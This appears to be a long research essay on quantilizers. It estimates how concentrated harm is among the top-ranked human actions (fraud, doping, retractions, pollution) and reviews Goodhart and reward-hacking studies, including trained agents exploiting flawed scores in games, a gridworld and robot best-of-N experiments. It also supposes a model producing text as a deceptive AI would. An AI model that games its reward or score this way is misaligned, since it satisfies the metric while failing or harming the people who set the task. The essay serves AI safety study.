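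Careless answers can distort the result. If nobody in this example doped but a fifth of the athletes answered at random, the same calculation would put doping at 10%. Athletes who distrust the method and deny doping would lower the estimate. Researchers have since returned to the figures from the two championships. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) revisits them in the light of further evidence, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods of asking.

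If the original estimates are right, R(q) can't exceed 2.3 at the World Championships or 1.75 at the Pan Arab Games, even if every medallist doped. The ratios in the die-roll experiments were also capped at low values because many people lied. The official test results at the World Championships would imply a ceiling of 200.

These ratios compare medallists with other elite athletes, who are a tiny fraction of everyone who runs. If 2% of club runners doped, doping would be about 22 times as common among athletes at the World Championships as among club runners. This higher ratio would apply to a quantilizer that drew from what all runners do, with a q small enough to reach championship level.

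### Retractions among the most cited scientists

In research, success often means citations, and the closest thing to a public record of wrongdoing is a retraction, a journal's withdrawal of a paper it has published. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) matched 39,468 retracted papers to a large citation database. They left out retractions that were clearly the publisher's fault and papers that the journal had replaced with a corrected version.

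Of the 217,097 scientists in roughly the top 2% of their subfields by career-long citations, 3.3% had at least one retraction. Among the top 1,000, the figure was 13.8%, or 4.2 times as high. Ranking scientists by citations received in 2023 alone gives 4.0% and 11.1%, a ratio of 2.8.

These ratios compare the very top with other highly cited scientists. Counting the names on retracted papers gives a rough minimum for the ratios relative to all authors. If the average retracted paper has five authors, there are about 197,000 names on the 39,468 papers. The top 2% come from a population of about 10.7 million, so at most 1.8% of all authors have a retraction, and fewer if any names appear twice. R(2%) would then be at least 1.8, and the ratio for the top 1,000 at least 7.5. With eight authors per paper, the minimum for the top 2% falls to 1.1.

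Much of the difference could come from how much people publish. Highly cited scientists with a retraction had a median of 270 publications, compared with 160 for those without. If every paper had the same 1 in 5,000 chance of retraction, a scientist with 170 papers would have a 3.3% chance of at least one retraction, and a scientist with 740 papers would have a 13.8% chance. A difference in output that large would explain the whole ratio of 4.2, and it would be irrelevant to a quantilizer choosing how to write a single paper.

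Field also matters. About 4.8% of highly cited scientists in clinical medicine had a retraction, compared with 0.4% in the social sciences. If all of the top 1,000 worked in clinical medicine, the ratio within their field would be 2.9.

Ranking papers instead of people removes the effect of how many papers each person publishes. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) reports that retraction rates are highest in top journals. But more people read those journals and try to build on famous results, so flaws in them are more likely to be found. The correction for undetected fraud at companies therefore applies here too. If flaws in the work of the top 1,000 scientists are three times as likely to be found as flaws in the work of other highly cited scientists, the ratio of 4.2 falls to 1.4.

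### Fraud or honest error?

A retraction doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Misconduct accounts for most retractions, but some authors withdraw a paper because they found their own mistake. Ioannidis and colleagues think those authors deserve praise. A scientist may also have had no part in a co-author's misconduct, and highly cited scientists with retractions tended to have more co-authors than those without.

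If misconduct caused the same share of retractions among the top 1,000 scientists as among highly cited scientists in general, counting only retractions for misconduct would leave the ratio at 4.2. But if it caused only a third of retractions among the top 1,000 and two-thirds among highly cited scientists in general, the ratio would be 2.1.

Organised fraud, such as paper mills' sale of authorship on fake papers, seems to occur mostly among less-cited scientists. Earlier research found that misconduct led to retractions about twice as often in electronics and computer science as in the life sciences, and a large share of the cases involved fake peer review or machine-generated text. Yet fewer highly cited scientists had retractions in those fields than in medicine. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that such fraudsters may settle for modest citation records, or get caught before they become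 famous.

Getting caught also lowers a scientist's rank. Lu and colleagues found that after a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. Authors who had reported the error themselves saw no such loss. According to *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026), several scientists with many retractions were highly cited over their whole careers, but only a minority were still highly cited in the most recent year. This may partly explain why the ratio is lower for citations in 2023 than for career-long citations.

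A ranking's rules can exclude every detected case. The data company Clarivate, for example, now leaves anyone with a retraction off its annual list of highly cited researchers. R(q) for known retractions is therefore zero on that list, though some people on it may have committed fraud that nobody has found.

### Famous findings that don't hold up

Most false findings never lead to a retraction. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations with the results of three large projects that had repeated published experiments. *Pandora's Box*, which summarises the study, reports that only 39% of the psychology findings replicated, compared with 61% of 18 in economics and 62% of 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate were cited more often than the others, even after the failures became public.

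A failed replication is even weaker evidence of cheating than a retraction, because an honest researcher with a small sample can get a false result by luck. Surprising results are probably more likely both to be false and to attract attention, so papers that fail to replicate could be cited more often even if nobody cheated. Experts asked to predict which findings would hold up did well, so readers may have cited some papers because they were interesting, despite doubting them.

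Other studies disagree about whether this pattern exists. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) reports that citations do not predict whether psychology findings will replicate. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* (2023) covers a field that uses mathematical models of living things, and reports that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 received about 30% more citations than the others. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports that, across 228 psychology papers, citations fell by an average of 14% after a failed replication.

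The ratio R(q) can't be large. If 61% of psychology findings fail, it is at most 1.6, even if all of the most cited findings are false. The maximum for the papers from *Nature* and *Science* is about 2.6.

The table gives the ratios for all of these fields. Where the rate at the top is unknown, it shows the highest ratio possible.

| Field | Top group | Rate at the top | Rate overall | R(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
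| Cheating by teachers in Chicago | Top 1% of classes by gain | 17% (estimate) | 1.1–2.1% (estimate) | 8–16 (estimate) |
| Likely doping in the Tour de France | Podium places, 1999–2005 | 95% | 80% (assumed) | 1.2 (estimate) |
| Doping at the World Athletics Championships | Medallists | Unknown | 44% (survey estimate) | At most 2.3 (estimate) |
| Retractions among highly cited scientists | Top 1,000 by career-long citations | 13.8% | 3.3% | 4.2 |
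| Retractions among all authors | Top 2% by career-long citations | 3.3% | At most 1.8% (estimate) | At least 1.8 (estimate) |
| Failed replications in psychology | Most cited papers | Unknown | 61% | At most 1.6 (estimate) |

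## The size of the harm, including harm that breaks no rule

Most of these ratios count the people who cheat, regardless of how much harm each one does. But the 1/q bound limits expected harm, so one enormous harm can matter more than thousands of small ones.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 equally likely actions are harmful. One of them does 90% of the damage, and the other nine split the remaining 10% equally. If exactly one of the ten is in the top 1%, R(1%) by number of harmful actions is 10. By damage, it is 90 if that action is the worst one and about 1.1 otherwise. Even if the top 1% included all nine less harmful actions but not the worst one, R(1%) by damage would be only 10.

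Skewed harm also makes the average hard to estimate. A researcher who examined 100 of these actions at random would miss the worst one 90% of the time, and would then typically estimate the average damage at about a tenth of its true value. The 1/q bound would still hold, but the designer would be multiplying 1/q by an average about ten times too low.

### Why a few frauds are enormous

Accounting fraud is about as skewed as this example. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, studied 1,173 cases from 2005 to 2021 of companies overstating their income, probably on purpose, and later correcting it. The largest 20% of the misstatements account for 92% of the total amount misstated. The paper measures each misstatement relative to the company's assets when fitting the distribution, so the skew isn't just due to differences in company size.

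The sizes of the misstatements roughly follow a power law: the chance that one exceeds x is proportional to x^−0.65. Raising x tenfold therefore cuts that chance only by a factor of about 4.5. A distribution like this has no finite average, so the average of a sample tends to keep rising as cases are added. The total is typically only about three times the largest single case, however many cases there are. Real misstatements can't grow without limit, but an average based on past cases could still be far too low.

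Cheynel and colleagues explain the pattern by what managers learn when they get away with fraud. In their model, a manager doesn't know whether the company's monitor can catch fraud. If a fraud is caught, the penalty rises more and more steeply with its size. Each year without detection makes the manager more confident that the monitor can't catch fraud, and so more willing to try a bigger one.

Suppose a manager starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the monitor is effective, and that an effective monitor would catch the fraud 30% of the time each year. After five years without detection, the manager should put the chance at 14%, and after ten years at 2.7%. If the gain is proportional to the size of the fraud and the penalty to the square of its size, the most profitable fraud is then 3.5 times as large after five years as at the start, and 18 times as large after ten. (This simple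 version leaves out the manager's interest in committing fraud as a way to test the monitor.)

More intensive monitoring can backfire in this model. If an effective monitor has a 60% chance of catching the fraud each year, a manager who goes five years without being caught will be nearly certain that the monitor is ineffective, and the manager's optimal fraud will be about 49 times as large as at the start. Cheynel and colleagues find that ignoring very small frauds can prevent large ones, as long as the punishment for larger frauds is steep enough.

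The data cover only frauds that were detected. If small frauds go undetected more often than large ones, the true distribution is even more skewed.

### Do the largest frauds pay best?

With harm this skewed, the number of frauds among the highest-payoff actions is a poor measure of the damage they do. Suppose 1% of actions are frauds and a fifth of those frauds are in the top 1% of payoffs, so that R(1%) by number is 20. If damage is proportional to the amount misstated, R(1%) by damage is 92 when the frauds in the top 1% are the largest ones and at most 2 when they are the smallest.

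In the model, a larger fraud brings the manager a larger gain, at least until someone notices. But restatements record the size of the misstatement, and the manager's gain may not increase with it. For example, a bonus for reaching a profit target may pay the same whether the manager overstates profits by just enough to reach it or by twice as much.

The newsletter Capital Gains argues that most of the money in a big fraud disappears through bad business decisions and through paying lenders returns that the business never earned. It also argues that people who turn to fraud to get rich usually fail quickly, and that the very large frauds come from people trying to stay rich. This is a commentator's opinion, but if it is right, the largest frauds would rank high by their perpetrators' wealth and much lower by what the fraud brings in.

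Victims can lose far more than the offender gains. In the earlier example of a chief executive who commits fraud for a $2 million bonus, shareholders lose $156 million, or 78 times as much. But a large multiple changes R(q) only if the multiple is different at the top. If every fraud cost its victims 78 times what the offender gained, the total harm would be larger, but the same share of it would come from the top.

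### When pollution pays

Some very large harms break few rules or none. From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, from a plant in West Virginia. The main American law on toxic chemicals, passed in 1976, exempted substances already in use. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to work out whether the pollution was profitable.

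By 1984 the company knew that PFOA was toxic, built up in human blood and had reached local drinking water. Executives met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, installing an incinerator to reduce emissions, and carrying on as before. They carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, in 1984 values:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits that depended on PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
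| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Damage to local people's health | $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

The health figure covers extra cases of six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, and values each lost life at $3.6 million. It leaves out environmental damage and everyone who lived further away. The penalties came to more than $1.1 billion, but DuPont paid most of that in 2005 and 2017. About $100 million set aside in 1984 at 9.8% interest would have covered all of it.

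An executive who cared only about shareholders would compare the incinerator's $18.8 million cost with the expected penalty. With a penalty of $100 million, the incinerator is worthwhile only if the chance of ever having to pay the penalty is more than 18.8%.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives probably expected a lower chance than that. When the American environmental regulator offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies submitted 11,000 risk reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. DuPont's case came to light only because a farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.

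Nobody knows whether the executives made such a calculation, or what chance they had in mind. The memo from the meeting records a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. The calculation also leaves out any damage to the company's reputation. If the executives had expected that damage to lose them another $100 million, the incinerator would have been worthwhile at a chance of about 9%.

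The health damage was about 20 times what DuPont saved, but the saving was less than 2% of the profits at stake. Teflon made with an incinerator would have ranked almost as high as Teflon made without one. The restaurant with underpaid waiters is a much smaller example of the same pattern, in which the most profitable option is harmful but a nearly identical option is much less so. How often a quantilizer would pick the harmful version depends on how often companies in DuPont's position pollute, which we can't learn from a single case. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender.

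### Carbon damage and profits

Carbon emissions allow a comparison across many companies. In *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages* (2023), Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer multiplied the direct emissions of about 15,000 listed companies by $190 a ton, an official US estimate of the harm each ton does. At that rate, a company that emits a million tons and makes a profit of $500 million does damage equal to 38% of its profit. Most of the emissions figures are estimates, because most companies don't report their own.

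Average damage was 44% of operating profit, but the median was 3.6% (University of Mannheim, 2023). The average was more than twice profits for utilities (Fortune, 2023), and it also exceeded profits in materials, energy and transport. Greenstone and colleagues found that these four industries caused 89% of the total damage. Damage also varied within industries. Among diesel railways, it ranged from 14.7% of profit at the 10th percentile to 31% at the 90th.

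*Carbon Burden* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2025) compares American companies' expected future carbon damage with their stock-market value. The damage from direct emissions alone exceeds the market value of 13% of companies. Those companies make up 9% of total market value, so they are worth about 30% less than the average company in the sample. Damage can be high relative to market value because a company's profits are low, so it doesn't follow that the most profitable companies do the most damage.

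Damage from direct emissions varies widely by industry. It is about 7 times market value for a typical utility and about 1% of market value for a typical financial company. At those ratios, a utility worth $20 billion would do $140 billion of damage, and a bank worth $500 billion would do $5 billion.

A few companies still account for much of the total. The 30 largest emitters among the 2,441 companies are forecast to cut their direct emissions by 0.5 billion tons a year by 2050, so they must emit at least that much now. That is a quarter of the 2.0 billion tons that all the companies emit. If these were also the 30 most valuable companies, R(1.2%) would be at least 20. The real ratio is probably much lower, because the most valuable American companies are mostly technology firms.

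When indirect emissions are included, such as those from burning the oil a company sells, the typical ratio rises to 66 for energy companies and 17 for financial ones, and damage exceeds market value at 77% of all companies. But including them counts the same ton of carbon several times, for example against an oil company, an airline and the bank that lends to them.

Even direct emissions can be a misleading measure of harm. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) the example of moving house. If a moving company carries your belongings, the emissions count against the company, but if you drive them yourself, they don't. Putting the company out of business would therefore lower corporate emissions without lowering total emissions. For a quantilizer, the harm counted against an action should include only damage that would not have happened anyway.

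### What everyone else gains

High-payoff actions can also do a great deal of good that the people who take them are never paid for. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to innovators. Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $90, and the innovator keeps 7% of the saving. The price falls to $90.70, so buyers gain $9.30 and the innovator gains 70 cents.

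Nordhaus estimated the 7% from the link between productivity growth and profit margins in American business from 1948 to 2001. He assumed that the innovator's share then falls by about 20% a year as competitors copy the innovation. Over the life of an innovation, the innovator keeps about 2.2% of its value, or between 1.3% and 3.3% under other assumptions. At 2.2%, other people gain about $44 for every dollar of the innovator's extra profit.

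That is an average for the whole economy, and it may not hold for the most profitable innovations. It counts only profits above a normal return on investment, and it doesn't subtract harm such as the pollution from innovations like Teflon.

*Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017) collects estimates from other research, which suggest that high-paying professions tend to harm other people and low-paying ones tend to benefit them. 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017) reports from one version of the paper that, for every dollar they earn, researchers bring other people $8.80 in benefits and teachers bring $2, while managers and financiers each do about 30 cents of harm.

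A 2015 draft by Lockwood and colleagues has enough detail for a rough concentration ratio. It treats finance and law as harmful, and engineering, research and teaching as beneficial:

| Professions | Share of workers | Share of top 1% of earners | R(1%) by number of people | R(1%) by size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 1.3% | 22.3% | 17 | About 65 |
| Engineering, research and teaching | 6.3% | 7.2% | 1.1 | About 15 |

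The last column is based on the assumptions that every dollar earned in a profession has the same effect on other people, and that top earners in different professions have similar incomes. In the draft, finance and law do harm worth 1.6% of national income. Within the top 1% of earners, people in these two professions do about 24 cents of harm per dollar they earn, or roughly $5 for every $100 earned by the whole top 1%. Since the top 1% earn nearly a fifth of all income, this harm is worth about 1% of national income, around two-thirds of the total harm from finance and law.

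The ratio of 65 is among the highest in the evidence so far, but it depends on some very uncertain estimates. The draft measures the harm from finance as the extra amount investors pay for funds that try to beat the market, and counts all of it as waste. The figure for law comes from Murphy and colleagues' comparison of countries, in which the effect of lawyers could easily be due to chance. The draft also treats managers as harmless, although one estimate it cites would put their harm at 7.7% of national income, nearly five times that of finance and law combined.

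The effects of people's work also probably don't grow in proportion to their pay. A teacher who earns twice as much as a colleague, for example, is unlikely to do twice as much good.

### Why benefits at the top don't cancel the costs

By the draft's figures, the top 1% of earners do more good than harm. For every $100 they earn, other people gain about $19 and lose about $5. A quantilizer that imitated them might also do more good than harm, but the 1/q bound doesn't guarantee this, because the bound limits only the harm.

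This gap in the bound is why Taylor worries about everyday actions that turn out very good or very bad. When people take these actions, the good and the harm might roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer could cause the harm without the good.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally likely actions each do 100 units of harm, and another 10 each do 100 units of good that the score leaves out. People then do an average of 1 unit of harm and 1 unit of this good, which cancel out. If the ten harmful actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 1% does 100 units of harm every time, the most the bound allows, and none of this good.

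Benefits can offset harm within a single action, depending on how the designer defines cost. If cost means net harm compared with doing nothing, DuPont's decision to carry on had no cost, because profits of $1.1 billion exceeded the $369 million of damage to health. Compared with installing the incinerator, the decision cost about $350 million, assuming the incinerator would have prevented all the damage. The second comparison is more useful to a designer because people could have had Teflon either way.

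Pay is a poor guide to how much a career benefits others. In 2005 an American needed to earn about $280,000 to be in the top 1% of earners, and 99% of teachers made less than $126,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% that ranked careers by pay would almost never choose teaching, but it would choose finance or law 17 times as often as people do.

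## What happens when demonstrations are ranked by a designer's score

Most of the ratios so far rank people by what they gain, and people choose their actions with that gain in mind. A quantilizer ranks actions by its designer's score, which may reward something nobody was trying to achieve. In that case, data on human payoffs can overstate or understate how harmful the top-ranked actions are.

Ranking by payoff may overstate how common harmful actions are among the demonstrations a designer's score ranks highest. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and payoffs follow a bell curve, with the harmful ones averaging one standard deviation higher. If the score is the payoff itself, harmful actions are 8.7 times as common in the top 1% as they are overall. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with payoff and is otherwise unrelated to harm, the ratio is 3.3, and at a correlation of 0.2 it is 1.7.

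The ratio may also be higher when actions are ranked by the designer's score than when they are ranked by people's payoffs. Suppose a designer scores deliveries by speed, and breaking the speed limit raises the score by two standard deviations. If couriers earn an hourly wage, they have little reason to speed, so perhaps only 1% of deliveries involve it. A study of their earnings would find no link between speeding and pay, but R(1%) by the designer's score is about 32. If couriers instead earn a fee per delivery and half of them speed, R(1%) is only 2. The quantilizer would speed on about a third of its deliveries in the first case and on nearly all of them in the second.

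### Asking a language model what a good person would do

A designer who has no record of people doing a task could ask a language model how a good person would do it, and use the answers as the base distribution. The model was trained on a lot of human writing, so most of its answers should be sensible. But it might describe what someone who wrongly thinks they are good would do.

Asking a model to answer as an unusually capable person should produce more useful answers, but it carries some risk. A brilliant biologist might invent something valuable that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. If the designer samples many answers and keeps only the best, the model may even produce what a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist would write. The 1/q bound limits how much this selection can raise the probability of such an answer, but it doesn't limit the answer's original probability.

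A careful prompt can also raise R(q) without making anything worse. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and 50 of those are in the top 1,000, so R(1%) is 5. If asking for a good person replaces 900 of the harmful actions lower down with harmless ones but leaves the cleverer ones at the top, then half of the 100 remaining harmful actions are in the top 1%, and R(1%) rises to 50. The quantilizer still does harm 5% of the time.

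### Quantilizing video games

Carey ran an early test of quantilizers on human demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing a task. One task was the game Video Pinball, where a player can keep scoring by nudging the table to keep the ball trapped between the upper-right bumpers. Carey counted this trick as harm and subtracted a penalty that grew with the share of time the ball spent there. The designer's score was the ordinary game score, which the players presumably also wanted to raise.

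Carey ranked 380 human games by score and trained neural networks to imitate either all of them or only the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. For comparison, a program trained by trial and error to maximise the score over 50 million frames of play ended up using the bumper trick.

The quantilizers did better than that program once the penalty was subtracted, but somewhat worse than the network that imitated everyone. There was no clear trend as q shrank, even in the game score. The experiment can't show whether the highest-scoring human games contain more of the trick, because the networks that imitated those games didn't reliably score higher. The top 1% of 380 games is only about four, which is very little to learn from. The 1/q bound also assumes a perfect copy of the top games, and a network that copies them badly may do things that none of the players did.

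In the other two tasks, the score rewarded something the players weren't pursuing. In Mountain Car, a simulated car between two hills has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The score measured how far to the right the car was, and the trial-and-error program learned to stay on the right-hand hill without finishing. Carey used 901 runs, all played by the experimenter. The quantilizers scored higher as q shrank, but they performed somewhat worse at the real task than a network that imitated every run.

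Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. Carey scored it by how far it leaned forward at the ankle, and the trial-and-error program leaned forward and fell over. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the 3,835 demonstrations while trying to make the robot hop, not to raise the score. Their runs tended to go better when the robot leaned further forward, so better runs tended to score higher. The quantilizer with q = 1%, which imitated about 38 of the highest-scoring runs, did substantially better than a network that imitated all of them. Larger values of q made little difference.

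Hopper shows that a score can be useful within the range of human behaviour and disastrous beyond it. People who are trying to hop don't lean until they fall, or at least not often enough to fill the top 1% of scores. But the two demonstrators knew the real goal and had no reason to cheat, so they are a poor model of fraudsters or dishonest teachers.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports an earlier test that used no human demonstrations. An agent moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one bad tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning program got a high displayed reward but a low true one. The quantilizing agent got about the same displayed reward but a much higher true reward. If it had split its time equally among the bad tile and four good ones, its true reward would have averaged 0.72. The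 test doesn't show whether harmful actions usually rank highest, because the researchers chose to give the bad tile the highest displayed reward.

### When the score is wrong at random

A more general approach treats the score as an action's true value plus an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens to the true value of the actions an agent accepts as it keeps raising the minimum score. This is the same as shrinking a quantilizer's q.

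If errors in the score are independent of true value, a bad action is as likely as a good one to be scored too high, and the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a high score usually reflects high value. For example, if value and error both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of actions by score have an average value of 1.9, and the top 0.01% have an average of 2.8. When true value has no upper limit, stricter selection can raise this average without limit.

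If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme values are much rarer than extreme errors, selecting more and more strictly on the score eventually yields actions that are no better than average. Suppose a fault in the scoring program adds 100 points to one action in 1,000, chosen at random. The top 1% of actions still have an average value of about 1.7, because the fault affects only about a tenth of them. But the top 0.1% consists almost entirely of actions affected by the fault, and its average value is no higher than that of all actions. Heavy-tailed errors have much the same effect, except that there are always rarer and larger errors at higher scores.

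Even then, the selected actions are no worse than average, and R(0.1%) is 1 if the fault affects harmful actions at the same rate as other actions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Independent errors can produce only the weak form, so harm is concentrated at the top only if the errors are linked to harm.

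The link between scoring error and harm is most direct when the error is itself a harm. For example, a score that includes a factory's profit but not its pollution is too high by the amount of damage the pollution does. If that damage is heavy-tailed, the factories with the highest scores will mostly be terrible polluters. Their value to society after subtracting the damage might still be average, since their profits are enormous too. But the 1/q bound counts only the damage, so R(q) could still be very high.

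### When errors go with harm

Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They examined two reward models, programs trained to predict how much people would like a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. In theory, if errors are light-tailed and independent, stronger selection should keep improving the answers. Yet earlier research with small reward models had found that answer quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

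Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of link. In the first, value and error follow bell curves and are correlated. When the score is high, each extra point of score then brings roughly

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

points of true value, where a is the variance of value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if bad actions tend to get inflated scores. If value varies more than the error does, the result is always positive, so a higher score still means higher value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.6, it is −1/3. But a score that bad would go down as value went up across the whole range of actions, and the designer could find this out by checking a few hundred ordinary ones.

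The second kind of link is harder to notice. In one example, true value is never below zero and averages 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when value is lower. In one version of this example, actions that score above 20 have an average value of only about 0.0025. Stronger selection drives value to its minimum, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

Selecting only the highest-scoring actions can also fail when the score's errors are light-tailed, if those errors are larger for worse actions. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated scores whose errors followed a bell curve but varied most for low-value actions. Selecting only the top scorers gave worse results than choosing at random. In one of the cases that failed, the score still ranked the better of two actions first about 83% of the time.

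The boom-or-bust argument about human payoffs has the same form. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied it to programs that answer a question N times and submit the answer with the highest score. If the scores of wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring correct one when N is roughly

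exp(d² ÷ 2s²)

where d is the gap between the averages and s is the gap between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, this happens at about 7 answers. With s = 0.2, it takes about 270,000. A designer who misjudged the spread slightly could be wrong about the danger by several orders of magnitude.

It also matters how common the overrated actions are. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs, whose probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One faulty score ranks the two rarest outputs highest, and another puts the commonest output first, although it is worthless. A quantilizer would get these average values:

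| q | Score that overrates the rarest outputs | Score that overrates the commonest output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0 |

With the first score, moderate selection more than doubles the average value, but extreme selection eliminates the gain. With the second score, even mild selection is harmful because the quantilizer produces the worthless output every time. People produce that output half the time, so its R(q) is only 2.

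Gui and colleagues examined sets of answers from language models to questions whose answers a program can check, including problems in mathematics, science and coding. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, the scores rarely failed among the highest-scoring answers, and every failure was in coding.

This is fairly reassuring, but each set contained only 32 answers per question, so the top answer represents roughly the top 3%. A fault confined to the top 0.1%, like the fraud in the earlier chart of sales months, would rarely appear. The failures are also only wrong answers, which may not harm anyone.

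In another test, Gui and colleagues used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model was given both question and answer, the top 1% of answers by score were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, they were correct 3.1 points less often than average. This shortfall largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so it may have come from the unfamiliar format more than from the missing information. Either way, changing the reward model's input can change whether the top-scoring answers are more or less accurate than average, even when the set of answers is the same.

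### Taking the best of N samples

Designers rarely use an exact quantilizer. They more often use best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and takes the one with the highest score. An output can be chosen only if it is drawn, and its chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its chance in a single draw. So best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and expected harm rises by at most the same factor. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit.

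For the same limit, the quantilizer gets better scores. With N = 10, the chosen output outscores a randomly drawn one about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the quantilizer with q = 10%. But finding the top tenth of the distribution accurately takes many more than ten samples.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as N grows, the true quality of best-of-N outputs either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising. A designer who can measure true quality can therefore look for a single peak and stop there. But most designers need a score because they can't measure true quality well.

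Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, looked for a rule that wouldn't get worse as N grows. Their objective was the expected score minus a penalty for making outputs more than M times likelier than they were originally. The rule that maximises this is to draw at random from the outputs with scores in the top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, a program can draw N outputs and pick one at random from the best N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks from the best 50.

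With this method, drawing more outputs no longer increases the risk. Suppose a scorer is wrong about which of two typical outputs is better once in every 1,000 comparisons. Best-of-100 could then beat a typical output up to 10 percentage points less often than expected from the scores, and for best-of-1,000 there is no useful limit on this shortfall. With M = 20, the shortfall is at most about 2 points however many outputs the program draws. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-N to remain the usual method, because it does about as well when the designer chooses N carefully.

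### A robot with a flawed scorer

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured harm directly. They used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm, with tasks such as putting fruit on a plate and handing over a can of soda. They defined a violation as grasping an object unsafely or touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

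The model proposed N short movements at a time. A second simulator, the scorer, predicted the result of each one, and the robot carried out the movement with the highest score. To make the scorer unreliable, Khattar and colleagues either added errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or made the predicted arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 tasks ten times for each setting:

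| Selection | Attempts with a violation | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Best of 75, flawed scorers | 9.1% | 47.0% |
| Best of 75, accurate scorer | 4.5% | 49.8% |

Choosing the best of 75 movements reduced violations to 0.88 times the original rate with the flawed scorers and to less than half with the accurate one. In principle, it could have made a harmful movement 75 times more likely.

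Some tasks went much worse. In one involving a banana, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50 when the scorer expected too weak a response from the arm, although the robot completed the task every time. Khattar and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only ten attempts, so the difference between four and eight violations could be luck. Results from a larger group of tasks near simulated people held up better when Khattar and colleagues repeated the test. With 18 attempts per task, violations rose from 13% at N = 30 to 20% at N = 75 when the scorer expected too strong a response.

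The main results are a favorable test for quantilizers, because half of the score was a penalty for predicted violations, while the 1/q bound is for harm that the score leaves out. The closest equivalent is a violation that the scorer failed to predict, and these became more common as N grew. In one analysis, Khattar and colleagues used the same set of recorded decisions to test a rule that rejected every movement the scorer rated unsafe. The number of decisions that still led to a violation rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Total violations could still fall because the scorer flagged so many of the others.

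The study also produced a score with no penalty for violations, though not by design. Khattar and colleagues searched for better weights for the two halves of the score, and for the scorer with 10-centimetre errors in position, the best weight for safety was zero. With that score, 9.2% of attempts had a violation, compared with 8.5% under the original weights and 10.3% with no selection. (These runs chose among the 75 movements at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.) So even a score that ignored safety did not concentrate violations among the highest-scoring movements. But errors that large make the score very noisy, which would keep the ratio near 1 in any case.

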